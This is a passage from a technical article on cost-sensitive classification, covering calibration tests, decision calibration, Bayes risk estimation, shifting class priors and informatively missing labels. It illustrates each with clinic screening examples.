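The first term is the same for every rule. The rest depends only on how many people the rule selects for treatment and how many of those are ill. So if a predictor gives the right average probability of illness among the people a rule selects, it gives the right cost for that rule, apart from the first term.

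If the predictor passes this test for every straight-line rule, and also for the rule that applies a threshold to its own probabilities, then thresholding costs no more than the best straight-line rule. Thresholding has the lowest expected cost of any rule when costs are computed from those probabilities, and passing the test means that the probabilities give the correct relative costs of the rules tested. The same argument works for any cost ratio.

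The specialist clinic's ordinary fit fails the test. If the clinic sends only the low group home and treats the other two, 40% of the treated patients are ill, but the model predicts 37.9%. A program could search for such discrepancies and correct them, although the corrected model would no longer be a straight line. The search can be slow when there are many measurements, and it needs enough data to tell real discrepancies from chance.

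Decision calibration, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, is less demanding because it applies the test only to the decisions users would make directly from the predictions. It lets users forecast their costs correctly, but a simple rule might still have a lower cost. At the specialist clinic's cost ratio, the ordinary fit leads the clinic to treat everybody and correctly predicts that 27.3% are ill. The clinic therefore correctly expects an average cost of 0.727 but does not learn that it could achieve 0.533. Decision calibration is most useful with many classes, where full calibration can require an impractical amount of data.

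An estimate of the Bayes risk would show how much a classifier could improve. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate it by averaging the minimum-risk rule's expected cost over all the cases, using each case's class probabilities but not its measurements. The method needs accurate probabilities. With the true ones, the specialist clinic would estimate the Bayes risk at 0.533, but with the probabilities from its ordinary fit it would get 0.727 and conclude that no improvement was possible.

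### Changing class frequencies

If the classes become more or less common after training, even a correct model can give wrong probabilities, and the user may not know the new prior. Robbins's method from 1950 can estimate the new prior without labels if the likelihoods stay the same. In the original screening example, healthy people score 0 on average and ill people 2, so the average score is twice the share of people who are ill. If the average rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share has probably risen from 10% to 30%, and the clinic should lower its cutoff from 0.60 to −0.07.

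*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* adapts this idea to neural networks and to priors that keep changing. The method converts a network's outputs into likelihood ratios and updates the prior as new cases arrive. These cases are unlabeled, so the method treats the network's confident classifications as correct when it updates the prior.

Counting only confident cases can give a badly wrong estimate of how common a class is. Suppose the clinic counts everyone with a posterior above 90% as ill, counts everyone below 10% as healthy, and ignores the rest. Most healthy people fall below 10%, but few ill people exceed 90%. The clinic would estimate that 1.6% of people are ill when the true figure is 10%, and repeating the calculation with the new prior would lower the estimate further. The paper therefore derives conditions under which its own estimates converge.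 If the prior changes smoothly and some further assumptions hold, the average loss from not knowing it shrinks towards zero over time. In experiments, the method had better F1 scores than its competitors when class frequencies changed a lot, but the F1 score does not account for the user's costs.

A class absent from the training data is harder to handle. If a new disease appears, a clinic cannot tell from unlabelled scores alone how common it is, because some people who look healthy might have it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, solve this by assuming that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between any two classes is a weighted sum of chosen features. They can then estimate how common every class is, including the new one, and use the posteriors to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Those posteriors can be wrong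 if the assumption does not hold.

### Missing labels

Costs can also affect which training data are best, even with a correct model. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness*, studied samples in which experts had labelled the clear cases and left many of the doubtful ones unlabelled. An unlabelled case provides less information about its class, but the missing label suggests that the case lies near the class boundary. A model that takes this into account can locate the equal-cost boundary more precisely than an ordinary model trained with every label, but it is worse at estimating how quickly the odds change with distance from that boundary.

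The partly labelled sample is better when the two errors cost about the same, because the minimum-risk cutoff is then close to the equal-cost boundary. Very unequal costs move the cutoff far from that boundary, where the fully labelled sample is better. For two equally common normal classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, with 30% of labels missing, the partly labelled sample is better at cost ratios between about 0.21 and 4.66.

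The advantage is tiny, about one extra correct decision in 80,000 with 2,000 examples and equal costs. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also tried the method on 76 gastrointestinal lesions, treating a label as missing unless seven doctors had agreed. At equal costs, the partly labelled model made 11 errors and the fully labelled one 14, too small a difference to be good evidence. The fully labelled model had the lower cost when one error was five or ten times as bad as the other. A clinic with a cost ratio of 20 should therefore get the doubtful cases labelled if it can afford to.
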